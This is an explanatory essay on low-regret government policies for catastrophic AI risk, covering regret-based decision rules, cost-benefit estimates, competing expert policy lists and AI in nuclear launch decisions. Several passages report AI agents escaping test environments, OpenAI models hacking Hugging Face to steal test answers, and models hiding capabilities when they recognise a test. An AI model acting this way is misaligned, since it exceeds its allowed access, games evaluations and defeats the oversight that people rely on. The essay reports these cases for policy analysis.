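# Low-regret government policies for reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI

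## What makes an AI policy "low-regret"?

A low-regret policy costs a government little, or pays for itself, even if the danger it addresses turns out to be small. The term comes from climate policy. People who work on AI policy now apply it to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, because experts disagree widely about how likely such catastrophes are and when they might happen, and governments have to set policy in the meantime.

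"Advanced AI" means general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as the best of today's. The most capable systems at any given time are called "frontier AI". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by nominees of more than 30 countries, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A single system may write software, summarise medical research and operate a computer. Developers create these abilities by training a model on very large amounts of data, not by programming them by hand. They understand the model's inner workings poorly, which is a large part of why the risks are hard to estimate.

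Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or the collapse or seizure of a state. There are four main routes to it:

- Misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks.
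- Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it.
- War. AI in military systems could speed up a crisis until leaders have no time to think, or could convince one side that it is about to lose its ability to strike back.
- Seizure of power. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the review's chair, Bengio worried that politicians might use AI to tighten their hold on power against their opponents, and said that such problems get too little attention.

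The evidence for these routes is uneven and goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control. Within a year, AI agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their testing environments. Those escapes fall well short of the definition above. But Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) note in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that the incidents sharpened the debate over whether AI development should slow down.

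Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may allow harm to occur first. Rules based on training compute show how an early measure can become outdated. Some governments attach obligations to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since raised performance by letting models compute for longer while they answer, and a training threshold may miss that entirely.

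Waiting is also a problem because the evidence may not arrive in time to be useful. AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Developers know things about their own systems that outsiders do not. Pre-release tests poorly predict how models behave after release, and models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

### Regret, with numbers

In decision theory, regret is the gap between how a choice turned out and how the best available choice would have turned out in the same circumstances. Suppose a town can build a sea wall for $10 million that would prevent $200 million of damage in a flood. If the town builds the wall and no flood comes, the regret is $10 million. If it doesn't build the wall and the flood comes, the regret is $190 million.

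In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret rule, which uses these gaps and needs no probabilities. The decision-maker finds the largest regret each option could leave, then chooses the option for which it is smallest.

In this invented example, advanced AI will prove either benign or dangerous, and a government can do nothing, prepare (hire experts, monitor, write emergency plans) or restrict AI heavily. The losses are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and include both the burden of the policy and any harm it fails to prevent.

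| Option | Cost if AI is benign | Cost if AI is dangerous | Regret if benign | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Prepare | 2 | 40 | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Restrict heavily | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

An option's regret is its cost minus the lowest cost of any option in the same case. That lowest cost is 0 if AI is benign and 25 if it is dangerous. Preparation has the smallest maximum regret, 15, so it is the choice under the regret rule. A government that looked only at worst-case costs would choose restriction, since 30 is less than 40 or 100. The results differ because regret excludes the 25 units that every option loses in the dangerous case.

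Someone who assigns a probability *p* to danger can compare expected costs instead. Doing nothing costs 100*p* on average, preparation 2 + 38*p*, and restriction 30 − 5*p*. Preparation beats doing nothing once *p* passes 2/62, or about 3%, and restriction beats preparation once *p* passes 28/43, or about 65%. The range between these thresholds is wide enough that a sceptic who puts the danger at 5% and a pessimist who puts it at 50% would both prepare.

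If heavy restriction worked much better, with a loss of 5 in the dangerous case, the largest regrets would be 95 for doing nothing, 35 for preparation and 30 for restriction. Restriction would then be the choice under the rule. Preparation's losses would stay the same, but its regret would rise because restriction had become a better alternative.

The label "low-regret" can therefore mean two different things. It can mean that a measure costs little if the risk is unreal. Preparation meets this definition whatever restriction costs, because preparation costs 2 in a benign world. The label can also mean that a measure leaves little regret in every case, which depends on what else the government could have done if the danger had been real. Preparation meets this definition only if restriction works badly. In AI policy the label usually has the first, weaker meaning, and anyone judging whether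 a particular measure is low-regret has to say which meaning they are using.

The gap between the claims matters a good deal if governments adopt low-regret measures in place of strong ones, but it would matter less if they added the strong ones as the evidence came in. Critics who call low-regret policies too weak are mainly concerned that they will replace stronger measures.

Minimax regret ignores whatever people know about probabilities. With the changed number, a government that puts the chance of danger at one in ten faces an expected cost of 27.5 from restriction and 5.8 from preparation, yet the rule still selects restriction. The result also depends on which options are on the list, an objection the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in the 1950s. Suppose we add a total shutdown of AI to the original table, costing 60 if AI is benign and 5 if it is dangerous. The rule rejects the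 shutdown, which has a largest regret of 60. But adding it raises preparation's largest regret to 35 while restriction's stays at 30, so the rule now selects restriction. Minimax regret seems most useful for finding the case in which a policy would look worst, and much less useful for deciding what to do.

### From climate policy to AI

Climate economists first used "no regrets" for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions that would be worth making whatever happens to the climate. Insulating a building, for instance, may save more in fuel than it costs. Most countries could cut their emissions by 10 to 30% at zero or negative cost through such measures, according to the IPCC (1996), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research.

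Many economists doubted that measures to cut emissions could pay for themselves, because they expected any such measure to have been taken already. The IPCC's third assessment traced the dispute to an assumption about the starting point. Studies built up from particular technologies assumed that the economy was running below its efficient limit, so a good policy could both cut emissions and save money. Studies that modelled the whole economy assumed that it was already efficient, which left no free measures to find. Side benefits can make more measures worth their cost. The IPCC (2007) found that these benefits sometimes match the cost of cutting emissions, though estimates vary widely.

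If an AI policy is supposedly free, why haven't companies or officials already adopted it? In some cases, market failures are a decent explanation. Bengio and colleagues describe several, including that harms from AI often fall on people who are not the developer's customers, and that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose business to a less careful rival. These are reasons to expect that some cheap and useful precautions have not been taken. But an advocate who cannot say specifically what has stopped a free measure from being adopted has probably missed one of its costs.

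The vocabulary then moved from cutting emissions to adapting to a changed climate. By 2003, when Willows and Connell published *Climate adaptation*, a British technical report on decisions under uncertainty, adaptation was a practical problem for governments, and planners needed words for measures that made sense across many possible climates. They did not settle on one definition of "low-regret". The Canadian report *Degrees of Change* defines low-regret options as those with low or negligible costs, so that little is lost if the future climate turns out not to require them. ClimateXChange's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish Government, also requires relatively large benefits under the climates that scientists predict, in addition to a relatively low cost. Its example of a sound measure is repairing leaks in water pipes, which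 saves water in any year and helps most in a drought.

Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, gave an early list of four "no regret" actions for AI in *Import AI 405*: building up independent testing of AI, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chip manufacturing and electricity, and improving security at frontier developers. Clark contrasted these with actions that people would regret if powerful AI came later than they feared. These included security so strict that it makes work at the laboratories miserable, mandatory third-party testing before release, and dramatic public demonstrations of misuse, which could lead policymakers to ignore later warnings.

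Security appears on both of Clark's lists, at different strengths. That seems right, and it means that "low-regret" should describe a specific measure at a given scale, because categories such as "better security" or "more testing" are too broad to judge.

Clark's test also differs from the one in the table because it is about timing. Clark asked whether an action would be useful if powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. Whether AI proves dangerous is a separate question, and some items do worse when judged on it. Chip factories and power stations are useful on any timeline, but they are expensive, and someone who expects AI to be dangerous may well regret having sped it up. Anthropic also needs chips and electricity for its own business. *Planning and Preparedness*, from the American research organisation RAND, is closer to the climate planners' idea. It asks which investments would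 benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The expected-cost comparison requires a value for *p*, and there is no generally accepted value for advanced AI. Régis and colleagues distinguish risk, where analysts can estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, from uncertainty, where they cannot reliably estimate one or both. Their example is cybersecurity, where people may know that AI systems can help with certain attacks but have no good estimate of how many more attacks an economy will suffer. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, from the free-market think tank AEI, makes much the same distinction and concludes that the usual risk-management processes are poorly suited to generative AI.

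Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. Planners ordinarily make a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways this goes wrong under deep uncertainty. Either the parties never agree on a forecast and nothing happens, or they commit to one and the plan fails when events diverge from it.

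Robust decision making, the main alternative, reverses the order. Analysts start from a candidate policy and test it against hundreds of plausible futures to find the ones where it fails. They then amend the policy, or add a signpost that would prompt a government to change course. They aim for a policy that works tolerably across most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. For example, a rule that puts strict duties on the three largest AI developers might work well while those three stay ahead. It fails if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because whoever copies them can run the model. An analyst who found that failure might add a security requirement, and nobody would have to agree on how likely theft is.

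This method still requires someone to judge which futures to include and what counts as tolerable. In the table, a government that could bear a cost of 40 in any future would find both preparation and restriction acceptable, while one that could bear only 30 would have to restrict. People who disagree about AI risk will probably disagree about that limit too, but that disagreement is easier to resolve than one over the probability of catastrophe, because it concerns what a society is prepared to lose.

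Régis and colleagues favour a guide from Mila, a Montreal research institute, that applies similar thinking to AI. The guide advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and stay able to adapt as knowledge improves.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Analysts can sometimes calculate the value of that capacity to adapt. Option value is the value of keeping a future choice open until more is known, and climate planners estimate it with real options analysis, a method from finance. *Simplified real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, from New Zealand's Deep South Challenge, explains why the method is useful. Communities overspend on protection if they expect too much warming and adapt too slowly if they expect too little, and the method puts a value on being able to speed up or delay.

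Extending the original table shows the size of the effect. Suppose preparation includes monitoring that reveals, in time to act, whether AI is dangerous, and that a late restriction works as well as an early one. The government prepares, at a loss of 2 units, and restricts AI only if the warning comes. Its total loss is 2 units if AI is benign and 27 if AI is dangerous. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss is 7 units, against 9.6 for preparation with no follow-up and 29 for immediate restriction. The option to restrict later therefore reduces the expected loss from preparation by 2.6 units.

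Preparing, then restricting if there is a warning, leaves a regret of 2 in both the benign and dangerous cases. Both claims are true of this policy, since it sacrifices little if the risk is unreal and leaves small regret in every case.

The option's value depends on the warning coming in time. If that happens in only half of cases, the option is worth 1.3 units, and if no warning comes, it is worth nothing. This is a weakness for AI, since models that can recognise a test may hide the capabilities that monitoring is meant to find. A government also needs the staff and legal authority to act on a warning, and these take years to build. That is the main premise of the "radical optionality" approach, which Bullock (2026) and others at the Institute for Law & AI defend.

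Better information is worth funding even when it doesn't change any decision today. The IPCC made this point about climate change in the 1990s, when it placed a high value on better knowledge of costs and benefits. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly argues that stronger evidence about loss of control is itself a safeguard, because regulators have to divide limited resources among many risks.

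Irreversible acts by developers or governments destroy option value. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A government that dismantles a team of specialists may need years to rebuild it. If it passes a badly designed law, firms and agencies may grow up around that law and resist its repeal.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether precautions are worth their cost. It puts a money value on small reductions in people's risk of death and compares that value with what the reductions cost, without using regret or a special theory of deep uncertainty. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and find that the United States spends far too little.

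They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They put the price of the package at under $400 billion over ten years, and suppose that it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so in a global catastrophe each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
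2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $7 million at the low end of its range. This figure comes from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. At that value the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. Discounting at 7% a year brings the benefit down to $646 billion.

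So even on cautious assumptions, the benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley think more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than twenty times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. The argument therefore does not need longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could adopt it for that reason.

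The weak point is the reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that all fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement. It also depends on how large the danger is. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the century's existential risk at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 5%. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, of which the package would remove roughly a twentieth. To accept the 0.1 points, someone who thinks the true risk is ten times lower would have to believe that the package removes more than half of it, and so should reject the calculation in its cautious form.

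AI is also a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, most of it on biological defences, and allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance research. On their cautious values, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. That threshold is low enough for many sceptics to accept, but it applies only to research spending. The calculation does not cover the costs of rules that delay useful products or restrict what companies may build, which never appear in a budget.

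The case for calling the pandemic measures low-regret is stronger. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics of that size have come about once a century, so the case doesn't depend on a forecast about AI or any unprecedented event.

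For AI measures with no such everyday benefit, the most useful tool from cost-benefit analysis is probably the break-even probability, which is how likely the danger would have to be for the measure to be worthwhile. In the table, it was 3% for preparation. People who will never agree on *p* may still agree that it is above the break-even point.

### Four questions for any measure

The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and for most AI policies nobody has numbers as precise as those in the table. Four questions help identify what matters.

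- What does it cost if AI proves benign? The answer should include delay, lost products and the attention of scarce staff as well as public money. This question alone settles whether a measure is cheap if the risk is unreal.
- What does it achieve if AI proves dangerous? A measure can cost almost nothing because it does almost nothing. The comparison should be with the other things that a government could have done with the same effort, since that is where regret comes from.
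- Can a government reverse it? A pilot scheme or a law with an expiry date keeps the choice open, and a government can accept more doubt about it than about a permanent ban or a release that nobody can undo.
- Who could misuse it? Powers to inspect AI companies or track chips would pass to later governments, including one that wanted to favour its friends or watch its opponents. Since seizure of power is one of the routes to catastrophe, a precaution that makes it easier may add to the risk it was supposed to reduce.

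## Which measures do people who disagree about AI risk both support?

Some people expect AI to transform the world within a decade, and others expect it to spread about as slowly as electricity did. Both groups support disclosure by AI developers, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical experts in government. They disagree about export controls on chips and about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models.

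### The July 2026 letter and the reply to it

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026) included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or deliberately limiting the speed of some frontier AI development. They were mainly worried about automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems.

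Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the letter's signatories wanted the option to slow down, since a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They published the letter soon after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

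In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, replied with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* It identified three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response.

IFP thinks the first claim has decent support. The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates from a simple model that AI will do over 99% of AI R&D tasks by 2032. It is less clear whether automation is already speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a faster trend with its Mythos models, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August 2026. IFP relies mostly on qualitative arguments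 for the other two claims.

IFP still wants the government to prepare, because the risks would be severe if they proved real and because an unprepared government would probably respond badly to a public outcry. IFP's example is the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would block useful AI along with the dangerous kind. The second reason should appeal even to people who worry more about regulation than about AI.

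IFP's version of pacing is also fairly mild. The government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences or new products. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

IFP chose its measures by five criteria. Each measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
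- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion is "low-regret" in the weaker sense. Fist and Khan, who work at IFP, use the term "low-regret" in a shorter version of the argument.

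The 23 recommendations that came out of this fall into seven areas:

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Transparency about automated AI R&D | 2 |
| State capacity | 3 |
| Guidelines for managing rapid AI progress | 1 |
| Verification technology | 6 |
| Resilience to cyber and biological attack | 2 |
| Extending the US lead in AI | 7 |
| International cooperation | 2 |

Verification means using technical and other methods to check how another party uses its AI chips without seeing that party's secrets. Verification and extending the US lead account for 13 of the 23 recommendations, and other authors' lists contain little of either. The measures to extend the lead include tighter chip controls, more electricity and easier construction of data centres. These fit IFP's purpose least well, because more electricity and data centres would also help companies automate AI R&D sooner. IFP responds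 that a longer lead gives the United States more time to manage the risks. That works only if American companies use the time for safety, and they are also racing one another.

### Preparing without a forecast

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, arrive at many of the same measures without claiming that full automation of AI R&D is close. Their argument needs four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will bring a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
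2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what their risks and benefits will be, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Competent institutions take years to build.

If all four hold, a government should start building institutions now and put off most of the rules.

Winter and Bullock accept much of the case for leaving AI to the market. They think overregulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution. But hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. The government would eventually step in if AI had comparable military importance, and an unprepared government might regulate harshly, or harm the industry without protecting the public.

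They also oppose strict precaution. A rule that developers must first prove their systems safe would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future, while authoritarian states continued the research. They doubt that officials can write good rules ahead of time. For example, Congress regulated home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once.

The proposal is "radical" in its scale. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending many times over.

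This argument supports a lot of spending, but not almost unlimited spending. A $10 billion programme with a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $200 billion, and preventing a catastrophe would easily be worth that much. The next $10 billion would probably achieve less because the supply of experts is limited. Political capital is limited too. Winter and Bullock accept that their measures will mostly be redundant if AI progress stalls. A government that had spent without limit would then regret most of that spending, but the same measures look low-regret at ordinary budgets.

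*AI Preparedness*, a report by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has the most systematic list for Europe. It contains twenty options under three headings: building the capacity to compete, defending Europe's digital sovereignty, and leading on global governance. They looked for options that would perform well across five different AI futures, and assessed each one for this robustness as well as for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation.

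This is robust decision making on a small scale, and an option that does well in five futures may still fail in a sixth that nobody thought of. Of the four tests, only robustness bears directly on regret if a forecast is wrong. The other three are more useful for deciding what to do first.

### What the sceptics accept and reject

All of these writers take the prospect of transformative AI seriously. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic intervention. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does disastrous harm by pursuing goals its developers did not intend, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting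 the Earth until better measurements settled whether it would.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject using probability estimates to set AI policy, because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They object in principle to the state limiting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection applies to requiring a licence to build AI models, but hardly applies to hiring more experts.

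They describe three groups of measures as "no regret":

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency requirements, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- Direct precautions, such as early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.

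Narayanan and Kapoor recommend further measures more cautiously, including promoting competition and the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They accept that such measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

They reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that falling costs will make restrictions ever harder to enforce. If everyone relies on a few models, a flaw in one of them exposes everyone who uses it.

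This leaves no obvious compromise with IFP over chip controls. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of the wider dispute, because concentrating control might help to contain a superintelligence but worsens the dangers they worry about more.

The best evidence of agreement between opponents is Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, from November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress accelerates rapidly. The *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply from the *AI 2027* side, calls the biggest disagreement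 "paradigmatic".

Even so, both sides think governments should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to have their own experts.

Both sides also agree that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve itself in this way, but concede that if it does, they are more likely to be wrong about everything else. Disclosure about automated AI R&D would therefore be useful to sceptics too, because it would help show which side is right.

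Some of the shared forecasts now look less accurate. Both sides expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods, until it could match top humans at nearly everything. The breakout at OpenAI, in which several copies of the models worked together to attack outside organisations, does not fit that expectation well. However, the policy agreements don't depend much on this forecast.

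The table compares the lists. A dash means that the measure is not among the main proposals.

| Measure | IFP | Winter and Bullock | Narayanan and Kapoor | Asterisk joint essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical expertise in government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
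| Independent testing or audits | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Cyber and biological defences | Yes | – | Yes | In part |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Verification technology | Yes | – | – | – |
| Chip export controls | Yes | – | Opposed | – |
| Open-weight releases | – | – | Yes, cautiously | – |
| No AI control of nuclear weapons | – | – | – | Yes |

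People who support the same general measure can still disagree about details that any bill would have to settle. IFP would require disclosure of risk management but leave the sharing of most data about automated AI R&D voluntary. Winter and Bullock want sensitive details to go to the government in confidence, while the joint essay puts more emphasis on informing the public quickly.

### Expert doubts about what is feasible

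People can also support a measure without believing that it will work or that a government will adopt it. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy about this in a Delphi study for RAND in January and February 2025. Participants in a Delphi study give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then reconsider.

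Over three rounds, the experts assessed the desirability and feasibility of 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might push AI developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They rated most categories as uncertain on both counts. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government-imposed restrictions on actors came out worst.

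The experts also grew more doubtful about the feasibility of most categories as the study went on. The later rounds may have revealed real obstacles, or participants may have drifted towards the more pessimistic views in the group, but with 24 participants it is hard to tell. The timing may also have mattered, since the study began as a new US administration was revoking its predecessor's executive order on AI.

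The experts thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and Romanosky and colleagues concluded that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary measures. That has held up fairly well, as California and New York have since passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies. The low rating for government restrictions looks more doubtful as a judgement of feasibility. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. But Nolan reports that the administration imposed these restrictions with few rules and little transparency, so they don't make a good case for the approach.

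MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late 2025 study of a larger group of 272 experts, concluded instead that voluntary action needs rules and enforcement behind it. The two results are compatible because RAND's experts were judging what was desirable and achievable in the United States, while MIT's were mainly judging how severe the risks are. Voluntary standards could be the easiest measure to adopt and still be far from sufficient to address the risk.

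### How much the agreement is worth

Several of the lists match, but the people who wrote them often know one another's work. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder with a "no regret" list of his own, signed the July letter and then, in *Import AI 468*, praised the 23 recommendations that IFP had written in response to it. Winter and Bullock discuss a proposal by Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Narayanan and Kapoor thank Hadfield for help with their essay. These connections don't make the recommendations wrong, but they do make four endorsements much weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be.

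People in the field also tend to approve of most safety measures they are asked about. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on whether leading AI laboratories should adopt each of 50 practices. On average the experts agreed with all 50, and 98% supported third-party audits. Such broad approval cannot help a government choose among measures. The low rating for mandatory audits in the RAND study suggests that approval of a practice is also weak evidence that the law should require it.

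The lists have changed over time. Muehlhauser (2023), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed 12 US policies, including licences for frontier models and large clusters of chips, and ways to shut those clusters down rapidly. Muehlhauser warned that none had received enough scrutiny and that some might do net harm. Newer lists still include two of the other proposals, incident reporting and independent testing, but mostly leave out the licences. So part of today's consensus probably exists because advocates dropped what their opponents would not accept. Agreement on the remaining measures makes them easier to pass but doesn't show that they are enough.

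The joint essay is stronger evidence, because the people who wrote it could be expected to disagree. It came out of a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. However, the workshop included only people willing to meet with those they disagreed with, which rules out the most committed opponents on either side.

### What most of the lists leave out

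These proposals include almost no limits on military use of AI. IFP would give the Department of War and the intelligence agencies several jobs, such as protecting model weights and tracking Chinese AI development, but proposes no limits on how they use AI. Winter and Bullock suggest governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would cover some military uses. Only the joint essay mentions nuclear weapons, as one example of a critical system that AI should not control.

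Officials' incentives get even less attention. Winter and Bullock want better pay and faster hiring. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to have at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. Neither considers what an official would gain by acting on an early warning or lose by ignoring one. The RAND study was about the incentives of AI developers, not officials.

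These gaps probably exist because the authors are mostly experts on AI companies and the civilian agencies that deal with them, not because anyone examined the missing measures and rejected them. For example, keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would burden AI companies very little and doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives, so it should be one of the easier measures for the two sides to agree on.

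## Should governments keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions?

Governments should reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons for people. A state whose weapons can survive a first strike gives up very little by doing so, and nobody could undo a mistaken launch. Limits on AI in the steps before that decision are harder to judge, because AI could prevent false alarms there as well as cause them.

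### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to decide on a nuclear strike and carry it out. The details are secret and differ between countries. The American system is the best documented, and in a suspected missile attack it would work roughly like this:

| Step | What happens now | Where AI could enter | What that would change |
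|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars later track the missiles | Classifying objects, spotting faulty sensors | Fewer false alarms if it works, unfamiliar errors if it doesn't |
| Warning assessment | Officers judge within minutes whether the attack is real | Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into one estimate | A faster answer, but one that officers can't easily take apart and check |
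| Advice | Commanders brief the president on options prepared in advance | Predicting the enemy's response, ranking the options | AI could steer the decision without making it |
| Authorisation | The president alone decides, and confirms his or her identity with codes | Approving a strike when preset conditions occur | A machine would decide whether to fight a nuclear war |
| Transmission | Command centres send a short coded order | Routing the order around damaged links, detecting forgeries | More reliable orders, though an error could block a real one or pass a false one |
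| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Replacing the crews | Nobody would be left to notice that something was wrong |

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile fired from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. After detection and assessment, a president might have under ten minutes to decide whether to fire land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. This option, called launch under attack, is the main reason the decision is so rushed.

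A ban on AI launch authority would prohibit AI from authorising a launch and prohibit any automatic firing that replaced launch crews. It would still allow AI in sensors, warning, advice and communications.

### Why the ban is cheap

Automatic launch would help a state only if a real attack came, its leaders were dead or unable to decide in time, no successor could give the order, and too few weapons would survive to retaliate later. An automatic system would do harm whenever it mistook something else for an attack.

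Suppose that a warning system catches every real attack and raises one serious false alarm per decade, and that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 per year. Over 1,000 years we would expect 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm would be real about 1% of the time. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, an alarm would be real about 9% of the time. That would be an excellent improvement in a warning system, but a machine that launched on every alarm would still start a nuclear war by mistake about once a century. These numbers are invented, but there have been several serious false alarms and no nuclear missile attacks.

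The best-known false alarm was on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites.

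The case shows that a warning system can report an attack with high confidence and be wrong for a reason its builders did not foresee. It also shows that a person can draw on knowledge from outside the system, such as what a sensible enemy would do. Unforeseen errors are a particular concern with machine learning because developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train on and have to rely on simulations and test launches.

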